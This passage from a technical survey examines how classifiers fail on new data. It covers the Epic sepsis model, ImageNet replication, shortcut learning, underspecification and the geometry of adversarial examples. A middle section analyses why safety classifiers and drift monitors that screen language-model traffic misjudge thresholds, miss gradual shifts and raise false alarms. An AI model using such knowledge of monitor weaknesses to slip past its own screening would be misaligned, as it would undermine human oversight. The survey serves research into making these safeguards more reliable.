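| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at all four health systems. On the same visits, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But no single threshold would suit all four systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, even though both had adjusted the classifier locally.

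The last column depends on both how common sepsis is and how good the classifier is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flag there was less likely to be correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If only 1.8 percent of Oregon's patients had had sepsis, and the classifier had caught the same share of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of patients without sepsis, about 8 percent of its flags would have been correct instead of 26 percent.

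The reason accuracy varied is less certain. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient arrives than when it develops in hospital. This is consistent with the two sites with the lower AUROCs being referral centres with more complicated patients, but four health systems are too few to separate the possible causes.

The classifier's measured performance also depends on whether a hospital counts stays or individual scores. The classifier computes a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted separately. When each score counted separately, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The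 higher figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, while the lower one is closer to what a nurse who has to answer each alert experiences.

The good results for the second version also have weaknesses. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, which removed 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases from the test. The label also requires a doctor's order for a culture and antibiotics, so untreated cases do not count as misses. Alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the alerts look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small, but the first version had already been sending alerts.

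### Remaking the ImageNet test

Hospitals differ in so many ways that a classifier's poor result seldom has one identifiable cause. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make new test data that differed as little as possible from the original. They collected 10,000 new photographs by following the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set, including asking crowd workers which candidate images fitted each class. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs and 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 ones.

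When Recht and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the original test images, the classifiers lay close to a straight line. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Goodhart's law suggests a different result. For years researchers had kept the designs that scored well on the same images, so the score had become a target and should have become a worse measure of ability. The newest classifiers, which had benefited from the most selection, should then have improved less on the new images than on the old. The old scores overestimated accuracy on new photographs, but they still ranked the classifiers almost correctly.

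The new photographs were probably a little harder. Recht and colleagues had recorded what share of the workers selected each image for its class, and when they kept only the images with the highest shares, the loss disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the loss to noise in those shares. If most candidates in the pool are poor examples of their class, an image that seven of ten workers select is more likely to be a mediocre one whose share is too high by chance than a good one whose share is too low. Matching new images to old ones on these noisy shares therefore lets in worse images, by the same arithmetic as in regressional Goodhart. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained.

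In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label photographs from both sets. The people were equally accurate on each, while every classifier did worse on the new set, even though the change in the photographs may have been slight.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that the same straight-line relation between accuracy on old and new data held for a wide range of classifiers and natural shifts, once they had rescaled the accuracies. The relation was weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, and for a collection of tissue slides in which the new data came from a different hospital. In 2022 Teney and colleagues showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that the relation can be reversed. This happens when a pattern helps on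 the old data but misleads on the new, so that the classifiers that use it most do best on the old data and worst on the new. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of which classifiers they compared. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation.

If classifiers that score higher on the old test also score higher on new data, it is sensible to choose the one with the best old score, though the size of its loss in accuracy remains unknown until someone labels new data. If that relationship has reversed, the classifier with the best old score is the worst one on new data. An engineer can't tell from the old test alone which situation applies.

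### Shortcuts, and classifiers that only look equal

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The network that recognised insects partly by the leaves behind them had learned such a shortcut.

In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1 percent from the other. The network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on held-out images from the same two systems but 0.82 at a third. Testing on the held-out images could not reveal the shortcut, because the hospital system was as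 useful for predicting pneumonia in those images as it had been in training.

More data from the same two systems would only have confirmed the shortcut. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Rules A and B in the plane are an extreme case.

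D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a model of an epidemic. In the standard model, early cases grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Suppose that early cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. That fits β = 0.3 with D = 5, and it fits β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well. But with the first pair of values about 6 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second about 30 percent. Early case counts can't settle which is right, however many there are. Someone has to measure how long people stay infectious.

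D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged about 76 percent and typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, it averaged about 20 percent and typically varied by more than 2 points from one copy to the next. Since the copies differed only by chance, this spread shows how much the training data left undetermined. Similarly, copies of a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease agreed on photographs from familiar types of camera but differed on those from a type missing from the training data.

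This conflicts less than it seems to with the straight line, on which classifiers with equal accuracy on old data should also have about equal accuracy on new data. The 50 copies differed far less on ObjectNet, a collection of newly photographed household objects, than on pixelated images, and Miller, Taori and colleagues also found the line least reliable for artificial corruptions such as pixelation. Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy may also make their errors on different groups of images.

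Shortcuts and underspecification call for different repairs. When training produces several equally good classifiers, an engineer can test them all on pixelated images or images from a new camera and keep the best. That is unlikely to work against a strong shortcut, because every classifier will probably have learned it. The engineer then needs training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as X-rays from hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia.

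### Thresholds for screening language-model traffic

Companies that offer language models often run a separate classifier over the messages to catch requests for harmful material. The false-positive rate is unusually important because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages, 1,000 of them are harmful, and the classifier catches 900 of those.

| False-positive rate | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
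|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 499,950 | 0.2% |

For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000. Whether it is tolerable for only 8 percent of flags to be correct depends on what a flag does. A false flag does little harm if it sends the message to a slower, more careful check, but if it blocks the answer or suspends an account, the system wrongly penalizes eleven people for each harmful request it catches.

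Engineers usually set the threshold by running the classifier on a collection of harmless prompts. For a false-positive rate of 5 percent, they choose the score that 5 percent of those prompts exceed. These prompts are often curated instructions, clear and polite, while real users write fragments, jokes, fiction and complaints. If real users' harmless messages score somewhat higher on average, more than 5 percent will exceed the threshold, even if the classifier ranks harmful messages above harmless ones as well as before.

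When real prompts score higher than curated ones, stricter thresholds exceed their planned false positive rate by a larger factor. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and that real prompts score one standard deviation higher than curated ones. A threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless curated prompts then flags 26 percent of harmless real ones, about five times the planned rate. A threshold set for 1 percent flags 9 percent, and one set for 0.1 percent flags 1.8 percent, eighteen times the planned rate. In the table's first row, the 0.1 percent threshold would produce about 180,000 false flags instead of 10,000.

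In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt. They set each threshold for a 5 percent false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had written. For a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples of harmless and harmful ones, the false-positive rate on the user prompts was 11.6 to 27.2 percent, depending on the language model. Four other detectors had the same problem to varying degrees. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5 percent in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

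With only 200 prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9 percent, but most results were higher. Thresholds set on equally few real prompts did better, so the small number of prompts was not the cause. Part of the cause was probably that MTK's stored examples of harmless text were also Dolly prompts. MTK therefore scored other Dolly prompts as especially harmless, which made the threshold too low.

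Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. It also lowered the detectors' catch rates, which had depended partly on flagging too much. Averaged over twelve groups of harmful prompts, a linear classifier on the internal signals caught 77 to 95 percent with the curated threshold but 40 to 71 percent with the realistic one. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42 percent on average, although their AUROCs were as high as 0.96. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no service could use in practice. The table's assumption that the classifier catches 90 percent is therefore generous compared with the results of these research detectors.

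A low false-positive rate is also hard to verify. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an engineer needs about 3,000 real messages that someone has confirmed are harmless, and the classifier must flag none of them. The test sets of real prompts in *Beyond AUROC* had 500 prompts each, which is enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 5 to 20 percent but not to verify a rate of 0.1 percent.

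### Noticing that the traffic has changed

Even a threshold set on real messages goes out of date as users and the products that send the messages change. Labels arrive late or never, so accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether the classifier's scores alone can give a warning.

The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from the start. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of messages below any given score. If the statistic exceeds a limit, the monitor raises an alarm. Leong chose the limit by running the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged, harmless prompts and allowing about 3 percent of them to trigger an alarm.

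Each of 800 trials began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. The trials covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, such as rephrased prompts and prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The monitor raised an alarm in every trial. Leong counted 86.8 percent as proper detections, excluding trials where the alarm came before the change or where a matching stream without any change also set it off. With 100 scores in the comparison, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average, but the delay varied by classifier and kind of change. For the switch to Singlish, the alarm took 94 prompts with Llama Guard, a screening classifier from Meta, and 32 with a smaller classifier.

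Detection was easier in these trials than in real use. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the monitor detected a sudden increase in harmful requests rather than a loss of accuracy. Traffic to a real service rarely changes so abruptly. When simulations kept new prompts at a constant share of the traffic, that share had to reach about 20 percent before the monitor detected them four times out of five. In the service with 10 million messages, harmful requests could increase a hundredfold and still make up only 1 percent of the traffic.

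Harmless but varied prompts caused the opposite problem, false alarms. When Leong tested the monitor on a mixture of ordinary prompts, including conversation, computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Resetting the alarm limit using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent, so the monitor, like the classifiers it checks, is unreliable on new kinds of data. Creative writing caused the most problems. One classifier scored 62 percent of the creative prompts as unsafe, and after Leong removed those, the rest still had scores unusual enough to trigger alarms.

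Changes in scores are also a poor guide to changes in accuracy. Under concept shift, the right answers change while the scores stay the same, as when a reader no longer wants a newsletter. A daily check for score changes would also have missed the flaw in the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, because its scores were not changing.

Leong tested conformal prediction as a way for a service to adapt after an alarm without waiting for new labels. With this method, the classifier gives a set of possible classes, large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent. To restore that share after a shift, the method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. This hardly worked for three of the four classifiers. Llama Guard represents each prompt by 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts, a rule that separates old from new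 perfectly is easy to find. No old example then appears to resemble the new data, so all of them get the same minimum weight and the weighting has no effect. When Leong reduced the representation to the 32 directions in which the prompts varied most before weighting the examples, the share of sets with the right class rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent. However, a set containing both classes always includes the right one without identifying it, and Leong did not measure how often that happened.

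Some services can't examine their own traffic because they have promised customers that no employee will read it. In the Microsoft paper *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose using a second model to estimate whether each decision of a screening classifier is correct. They tested three classifiers on 13 public collections of prompts and always evaluated the second model on a collection it had not seen. The classifiers were right 58, 68 and 69 percent of the time, averaged over the collections. A large language model given ten worked examples judged whether their decisions were correct with up to 84, 79 and 83 percent accuracy, respectively.

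Since each decision is either "harmful" or "harmless", a model that correctly identifies wrong decisions also identifies the right answers. The second model is therefore a better screening classifier, and the comparison measures how much better. It can still fail on unfamiliar data, as the first can, and for one of the three classifiers the most accurate version helped on only 6 of the 13 collections. For cases where even machines are not allowed to read the messages, Faulkner and colleagues gave a small network only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each one. Compared with trusting every decision, its accuracy was 0.9 points higher for one classifier, 3.1 points higher for another and 0.5 points lower for the third.

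## Sparse data and unused dimensions as the cause, 2018 to 2026

A classifier often fails on new data because its training set contained no examples of that kind. Starting in 2018, several groups argued that adversarial examples have a similar cause. Photographs fill only a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and its dimension is the number of independent ways a typical example can vary slightly and still resemble the rest. Haldar and colleagues estimated this number by three methods and got 13 to 38 for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The other directions lead off the manifold, and the training examples contain little or no information about where the decision boundary should lie along them.

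### More directions than examples can cover

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculated how little of the relevant space a training set covers. If an attacker can move any point on the data manifold by up to ε, a robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube of points within ε of the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the input space, though the manifold may have only a few. Adversarial training can at best guarantee correct answers inside balls of radius ε around the training examples, and these balls can miss nearly all of the tube.

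Suppose the training examples form a square grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet, just close enough together that every point of the sheet is within ε of one. Balls of radius ε around the examples then cover the whole sheet. But if the input space has d dimensions, they cover at most π/d of the tube, which contains every point within ε of the sheet. That is 3 percent for d = 100 and 0.1 percent for d = 3,072. The share is this small because in many dimensions nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface. A point 0.99ε from the sheet is inside a ball only if there is a training example within 0.14ε of the nearest point on the sheet.

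Covering the tube would therefore take at least d/π times as many examples as the grid has, or nearly a thousand times for d = 3,072. The number of examples needed rises much faster for manifolds with more dimensions. For a 20-dimensional manifold, doubling the number of unused dimensions multiplies the number of examples needed by about a thousand.

A classifier can still be right where it has no examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Moving an input straight off the manifold takes it farther from all the examples, so the closest one usually stays the same. They proved that when the two classes lie on parallel k-dimensional sheets, a method with guarantees only inside balls around the training examples needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule. For k = 20,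 that is about a thousand times as many.

They tested this on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, each with 1,000 random training points, and added input dimensions that were always zero. Neural networks became steadily easier to fool as dimensions were added, but the nearest-neighbour rule still correctly classified the inputs that had fooled them. The rule needs densely packed examples, which is why it fails on Gilmer and colleagues' 500-dimensional spheres. In the circle test, however, both methods had the same examples and the same gaps, which suggests that missing data only makes a misplaced boundary possible and the training method determines whether one occurs.

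### A boundary that hugs the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe where neural networks put the decision boundary. They trained a network on red and blue clusters of points, arranged like a chessboard on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a three-dimensional cube. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet instead of forming vertical walls between the clusters, with shallow dimples that took it just below each red cluster and just above each blue one. A small vertical move can therefore take a point from any cluster across the boundary. Rule B, the tilted line in the plane, is a simple case, with a boundary that passes 0.1 below the positive examples and 0.1 above the negative ones.

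According to Shamir and colleagues, training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position. Wherever it is on the wrong side of some examples, training moves it towards the sheet, so it soon lies close to the sheet everywhere. A slower phase then forms the dimples. These can be shallow if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, and a gently curved boundary is easier to learn than one with sharp bends.

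Nobody can look at a boundary in thousands of dimensions, so the evidence from real images is indirect. Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary while training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That fits the two phases, but the distance was already small at the start, and an average can't show whether the boundary has dimples.

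Their attacks on trained networks are better evidence. They approximated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They then split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part off it. The part along the manifold was small and barely affected the network's scores, but it made visual sense. When the attack changed the answer from 8 to 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8, and when it changed the answer from plane to ship, this part coloured the grass blue like the sea. The part off the manifold looked like noise and was almost enough to change the answer on its own. Compared with an unrestricted attack, one that had to stay on the manifold needed much larger changes, while one that had to stay off it needed only slightly larger changes.

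Shamir and colleagues also use the dimples to explain the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognise animals from altered, apparently mislabelled images. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats. Altering a cat moves it down by 2ε, across the boundary, and it gets a new label. A second network has to put its boundary above these altered images. If it also leaves a gap of about ε, its boundary ends up where the first network's was, with the unaltered cats on the correct side.

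This explanation should also apply to the adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed to fool only one network, because those images had crossed that network's boundary too. Yet a second network learned nothing useful from them. The model also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem. They hope that the shape of the data manifold, which all the networks share, will help explain it.

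### Weights that training never changes

In 2023 two of the same group's ideas received a proof for simple networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with the score

N(x) = u1·max(0, w1·x) + … + um·max(0, wm·x).

Each of the m terms is a neuron, which is active when wi·x is positive. Training adjusts the weight lists w1, …, wm and leaves u1, …, um fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. The input has d dimensions, and all the training examples lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of them unused.

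Every correction to a weight list is a multiple of a training example, so it lies in the subspace. The part of the list perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, like the weight on x2 in the plane. This also explains the result of the two-circle experiment, where the added inputs were always zero.

These leftover weights make the score slope steeply off the manifold. With the standard starting weights, the leftover part of each neuron has a length of about √(ℓ/d). If k neurons are active, the slope is a sum of k such parts, each multiplied by plus or minus 1/√m. Because their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the sum has a typical length of

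√(k/m) · √(ℓ/d).

Melamed and colleagues proved that the slope is almost certainly at least 1/√2 times this typical value. If half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the dimensions are unused, the typical slope is 0.67. A score of 5 would then fall to zero after the input changed by a length of 7.5, if the slope stayed constant. For comparison, an input with 3,072 values of about 1 has a length of 55.

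A slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the answer will change farther on, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a small change off the manifold reverses the answer. The same direction works for every input, though its sign may differ. However, the proof needs far more unused dimensions than neurons. Even if all of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions were unused, the proof would cover networks of at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof technique, and larger networks behaved similarly in their experiments.

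The explanation suggests two remedies. Starting with smaller weights makes the leftovers proportionally smaller. Penalizing large weights shrinks the leftovers a little at every step, and no example pushes them back up. If each step shrinks them by 0.01 percent, less than 1 percent of their original size remains after 50,000 steps. In a test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with unrestricted changes and with changes off the manifold, but made almost no difference to how easily changes along the manifold fooled it.

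Real photographs do not leave any large set of directions completely unused. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 percent of the variation, and the other 2,856 account for the rest. Training can adjust the weights in those 2,856 directions too, so the argument holds only approximately for real photographs.

### Faint differences in many dimensions

Haldar and colleagues disagree with Melamed and colleagues about fully trained networks, mostly over whether the limit of endless training matters in practice. Haldar and colleagues argue that the leftover weights would lose their influence if training never stopped, because the other weights keep growing. Melamed and colleagues don't deny this, but they point out that the corrections soon become so tiny that training effectively stops long before that happens.

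Haldar and colleagues argue that even an ideal, fully trained network would be fragile, because real data vary slightly off the manifold. In their model, each class consists of several clusters of examples, and each cluster is shifted by a small random amount in every dimension of the input space. These shifts help identify the cluster and hence the label, so the network learns to use them.

A linear example shows the effect. Suppose one informative input is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and another g inputs are 1/√g for positive examples and −1/√g for negative ones. When g is large, these g inputs are too faint for people to notice. A fully trained linear classifier finds the boundary farthest from the examples in L2. Its weights are proportional to the values of a positive example, so each example's distance from the boundary is √2 in L2 and 2/(1 + √g) in L-infinity.

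| Faint inputs (g) | Size of each | L2 distance to boundary | L-infinity distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 1.41 | 0.036 |
| 150,000 | 0.0026 | 1.41 | 0.0052 |

A classifier that used only the informative input would have a distance of 1 in both L2 and L-infinity. The fully trained classifier is therefore more robust in L2 but far less robust in L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had proved for concentric spheres that no single boundary can be the most robust in both.

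Haldar and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer neural networks. They define the dimension gap as the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. As the gap grows, the size of an off-manifold change that is enough to fool the network shrinks towards zero in the L-infinity norm, while in the L2 norm it shrinks and then levels off. The network's accuracy on ordinary data does not fall. The proof assumes that the clusters are well separated and that the random shifts are neither too large nor too small.

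The faint shifts in this model also occur in new examples, so they are useful but fragile features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. They differ from leftover weights, which reflect no pattern in the data, but both become more harmful as the number of extra dimensions increases.

Experiments only partly separate the effect of leftover starting weights from that of faint class differences. In simulations with 100 meaningful dimensions, smaller starting weights and a penalty on weights made networks only slightly more robust, which suggests that leftover weights were not the main cause there. Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders of increasing width, which contain no information, to MNIST digits. As the borders widened, the L-infinity change needed to fool a network fell, and the L2 change fell and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. But the borders are identical in both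 classes, so this test shows that extra dimensions make networks easier to fool without showing that faint class differences are the reason. A test with photographs of dogs and churches has the same limitation. Networks were easier to fool at higher resolutions, although the estimated dimension of the data hardly changed.

### Directions that training learns slowly

Engineers can remove unused dimensions by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Earlier studies found that this did not improve robustness as much as it should have if unused dimensions were the whole cause of brittleness. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) offers the explanation that the troublesome directions are useful, but training takes too long to learn them.

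Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Checking for a beak settles those cases, though this feature varies much less. Suppose wing length is measured from the midpoint between the classes, with longer wings positive, and the largest insects measure 10. The beak feature is 1 for birds and −1 for insects. With a weight of 1 on wing length and 11 on the beak, the classifier gets every animal right, but the largest insects are only 0.09 from the boundary. Raising the beak weight to 100 increases that distance to 0.9.

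Gradient descent reaches the first set of weights long before the second. Its step size has to suit the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, usually the one in which the data vary most, so a step that is right for wing length is far too small for the beak. If one feature has 100 times the spread of another, the loss curves about 10,000 times as sharply along it, and the weight on the feature with less spread takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps to settle. In one of the paper's small experiments, a network had 100 percent accuracy on both training and test data after 100 passes through the data, but its boundary kept moving away from the examples long afterwards, an improvement that the accuracy figures did not reflect.

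The paper proves this difference in speed for linear classifiers and for two-layer networks without the max(0, ·) step. It recommends longer training or second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss in each direction, and reports large gains in robustness from both. The gains were smaller in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training.

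This advice is the opposite of the remedy for Nakkiran's black and white images, where the network became fragile late in training by fitting wrong labels. In the bird example, the labels are right, and the network is fragile because it has not yet given enough weight to a reliable feature. A real dataset probably has both problems, so the best time to stop training is hard to predict.

### Sixty-six million squiggles

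If sparse data is the cause, more examples from the data manifold should improve ordinary accuracy without protecting a classifier off the manifold. This can't be tested cleanly on photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold is. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore introduces a task with a known manifold. A program turns a short list of random numbers into a 60-by-60 image of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program also calculates the correct answer, so labels are exact and the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

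A standard image network, ResNet-34, reached 98.75 percent test accuracy after training on 66,355,200 of these images without repeating any, compared with 89.35 percent after the same number of training steps on about 33,000 images and 97.95 percent on about 2 million. Most of its remaining errors were on hard cases, such as curves that only just touched. More than half of the misclassified images were extremely close to the true boundary, compared with 6 percent of all images.

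Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in two ways. In the first, they changed the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86 percent, with errors on both easy and hard curves. In the second, they changed only the numbers that generate the curve, so that every altered image was still a genuine example, and recalculated the correct answer. They tried nine strengths of this attack, and the most effective reduced accuracy only to 94.8 percent. Stronger attacks worked less well because a large change to a curve often makes it easier to classify. The new errors were mostly on curves that people also find ambiguous.

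The second attack had fewer options because it searched far fewer dimensions, but that difference is part of the explanation being tested. After training on 66 million examples, the network was reliable on the manifold but still very easy to fool just off it. Not all adversarial examples are off-manifold, however. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, every error the search found was on the manifold.

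### Why random noise misses the errors

Adding random noise to images is a much less effective way to find nearby errors than an adversarial attack, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and looked for the smallest adversarial change to each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes on every image for which the attack succeeded. The figures below are medians over pairs of classes, for test images.

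| Test | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 89.96% of all images |
| Any of 2,000 random changes, up to 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% of the attackable images |
| Any of 2,000 random changes, up to 5 times | 2.57% of the attackable images |
| Any of 2,000 random changes, up to 10 times | 40.57% of the attackable images |

For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2 percent of images. Random changes up to ten times as large succeeded on only 2.5 percent of those images.

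Sutton and colleagues proved that when the boundary near an image is flat, the chance that a random change crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The measured failure rates are much higher than a flat boundary would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of up to ten times the distance to a flat boundary would cross it less than once in 50 million tries, so 2,000 tries should almost never include a crossing. Either the real boundaries curve towards the images or the attack missed some closer errors.

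They also found that training CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images did little for robustness and greatly reduced accuracy. Kindermans and Staats found the reverse with squiggles. Training with noise removed most adversarial errors and left mainly the ambiguous cases. The amount of noise and data may explain the difference. One of their networks trained with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.08 in every pixel, and therefore also in the direction of the attack. Such noise would push an image across a flat boundary 0.15 away about 3 percent of the time, which is often enough to learn from in 66 million images. A simple line drawing probably also stays recognizable under heavy noise better than a tiny photograph.

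### Images that a network classifies as cats

These accounts all concern the boundary near real examples. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define the "cat" region, for example, as every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1 and take small steps along the gradient of the log probability of "cat", clipping the values to that range after each step.

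They then measured the dimension of up to a million such images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ1, λ2, … of the images along their principal components:

(λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. With a limited sample, the measure underestimates the number of dimensions when it is high.

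| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's main illustration mixes the two measures when it compares 3,060 dimensions for the network with about 20 for natural images, but the gap is very large on either measure. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially many images that people would reject. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

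The participation ratio of 3,060 mostly reflects the noise that the search began with. A million images of pure random noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. The search therefore changed the noise very little, which confirms that such a small change is enough to make the classifier confidently label noise as "cat". A search with a different starting point could give a very different ratio.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven because the photographs in CIFAR-10 are a sample of what cameras record, not of everything that people would recognize. People still see a cat when faint static covers a photograph of one, whichever of the 3,072 dimensions the static is in, so the region that people would call "cat" also extends at least a little way in every dimension.

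### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why high-dimensional regions should make networks fragile. They replace the "cat" region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point in a space of D dimensions, and calculate the average squared distance to it from another random point:

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]².

R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The sixths arise because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. That whole difference counts towards the distance in each of the D − d dimensions where the ellipsoid has no extent, but only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts in the other d dimensions.

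For D = 3,072 and a small d, the squared distance is about 500, almost the same as between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions and radii from 6 to 30. That matches their simulation, but their formula gives only about 11, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

In the formula, more dimensions bring a region closer only if the region is also large. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6 whatever the value of d, so a tiny ellipsoid with 3,072 dimensions is just as far away as a tiny one with a single dimension. The model illustrates why large regions are closer, but it doesn't reproduce the tiny changes that fool real networks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing every value by the usual limit of 8 brightness steps moves an image by only 1.7.

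### What eighteen networks can show

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on their 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracies ranged from zero to above 70 percent. The regions of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and were farther from random noise. The average squared distance ranged from near zero for the networks whose regions had the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

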